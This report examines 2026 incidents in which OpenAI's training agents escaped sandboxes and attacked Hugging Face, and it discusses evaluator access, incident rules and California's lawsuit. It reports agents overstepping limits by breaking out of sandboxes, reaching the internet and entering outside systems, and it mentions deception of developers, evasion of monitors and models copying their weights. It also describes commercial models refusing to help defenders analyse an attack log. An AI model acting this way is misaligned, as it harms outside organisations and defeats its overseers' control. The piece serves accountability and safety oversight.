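OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents attack its rebuilt environment. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and some of these weaknesses let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming training. It says it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a more difficult route may exist.

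One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web's software relies on, so it affected many other companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have since released one. The article also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the incidents that became public were a small part of the total.

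Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on July 23 and said in an August 31 post that it had also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The pauses were short, though they gave engineers time to make repairs, and the companies themselves decided when to end them. The September escape happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defences. A single pause after an incident is unlikely to be enough, because each new model may find weaknesses that the last one missed. Having agents attack the environment before training restarts is a better precaution, provided that those agents are at least as capable as the model it has to contain.

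### Defenders whose AI tools refused to help

Hugging Face first used commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, to analyse the attackers' log, but their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders fewer restrictions on security work. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, had asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, and for the attack's details to be released for others to study. OpenAI published its technical report a month later.

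Approving defenders in advance is sensible, but it helps only those who apply before they need access. Hugging Face, a well-known AI company with its own security team, still lacked the right access when it needed it. A hospital or small software firm is even less likely to have it.

The argument against wider access is that attackers would gain it too. The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and criminals already run agents on stolen API keys. A key stolen from an approved defender would be worth more than an ordinary one, because the model would refuse fewer requests.

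How much a refusal matters depends on the task. Having a model explain an attack log helps an attacker little but may save a defender days, and refusing protects nobody if a free model can do the same work. Refusing to write a new exploit can offer more protection, because the best closed models are better at this than any model an attacker can download. Providers could therefore let many more customers analyse malicious code while allowing only a small, closely supervised group to write it. The filters in July evidently did not make that distinction. Until filters do, security teams should keep an open-weight model ready on their own machines.

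### METR's proposal for independent investigations

So far, AI companies have largely decided which incidents outsiders may examine. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies record all such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work, according to The Decoder. In May, before the attack, METR had published a report documenting 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

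METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove part of that data to see how the model's behaviour changes. This experiment would be the best check on OpenAI's theory that its own training rewards led to the attack, but it would be slow and expensive. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that shorter ones could establish the basic facts first.

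The investigation by Wijk and colleagues fell far short of this standard. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI at first offered the investigators only two of the six days they eventually spent on site. The article fairly calls the result "not exactly a complete study". But the investigators contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' goals, so they could reach an independent judgement on an important question.

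METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's monitoring system in a separate trial of closer access between July 21 and August 11. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort and could not take their OpenAI-issued devices off the premises. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its products' safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

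OpenAI received a 61-page report on the trial, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers were not allowed to disclose anything it removed, so readers cannot judge whether something important is missing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12 Amodei promised that independent evaluators would work inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise for his company and spoke of "employee-like access".

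The case for such access is that the usual outside test comes too late. Evaluators have generally received a finished model shortly before its release, but OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that no test of a final version could have caught that incident. It also says much of the risk lies in how a company supervises a model and responds to warnings, which an outsider cannot learn from testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in the matter, since it wanted to become such an evaluator, but the events of May and June support its argument.

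Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

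- Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and will check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of alignment that OpenAI carries out late in training.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

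Many safety researchers said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the research teams, and that a footnote in OpenAI's announcement describes METR's assessment as less extensive than the one METR had proposed.

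OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but says the terms do not meet Altman's commitment.

The restrictions on talking to staff are the most worrying. One OpenAI team saw warning signs in May that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand. An evaluator who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have made the connection, but one who could see only selected models and talk only to approved staff probably would not have.

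Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, on terms that are better than those of the summer trial in one respect. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withholds something important, readers of Apollo's report should at least learn that Apollo's access was limited.

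### Which rules are binding

Most government measures relevant to these incidents are voluntary or not yet in force. Two binding laws are already in force, but neither clearly covers an attack like the one in July.

| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Relevant content |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Mentions self-replication as a possible risk. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents |
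| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, companies choose whether to sign | Signatories assess the risk of losing control of a model. They report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Yes, since January 2026 | Large developers must follow a published safety framework and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours |
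| AI Kill Switch Act | No, it is a bill introduced in Congress | Developers would need to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators |
| US-China incident channel | No, it is an arrangement between governments | The two countries would exchange information about AI incidents |

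OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU code, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The code's five-day deadline explicitly covers cases in which a model copies out its own weights. It is less clear how far these duties apply to a research model that a company never puts on the market, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

California's law has a different gap, because it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in July. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

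The effect of California's requirement to follow a published framework depends on what the framework contains. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed autonomous replication as a subject for research, outside the three areas in which high capability triggers mandatory safeguards. Cybersecurity is one of those three areas, so the framework covers the hacking that a replicating agent would need. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework.

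The Kill Switch bill has a similar problem with tests. Its sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face attack. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that developers would have to report only a short list of severe events, and only when these occur outside "structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. To cover such incidents, a rule would have to depend on whether an agent reached someone else's systems, regardless of what it was doing at the time.

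The White House accord has had some effect even though nobody can enforce it. OpenAI cites it as a reason for bringing in the four assessors. But a company that promises an independent assessment can still set the terms, as the dispute over access shows.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an inquiry into AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. An official confirmed this to Reuters on September 30. The inquiry could lead to enforcement, but it creates no new duties.

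### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, the same day the company signed with its assessors. He argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because it endangers the public, and that the company's promises about safety were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from those practices. If he succeeds, a court could require the kind of safeguards that OpenAI has so far adopted voluntarily.

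In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta calls the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and says it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

OpenAI is right that the problem is wider, since Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in four incidents. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and the company's own report supports that allegation. According to the report, OpenAI staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission about six weeks before the attack.
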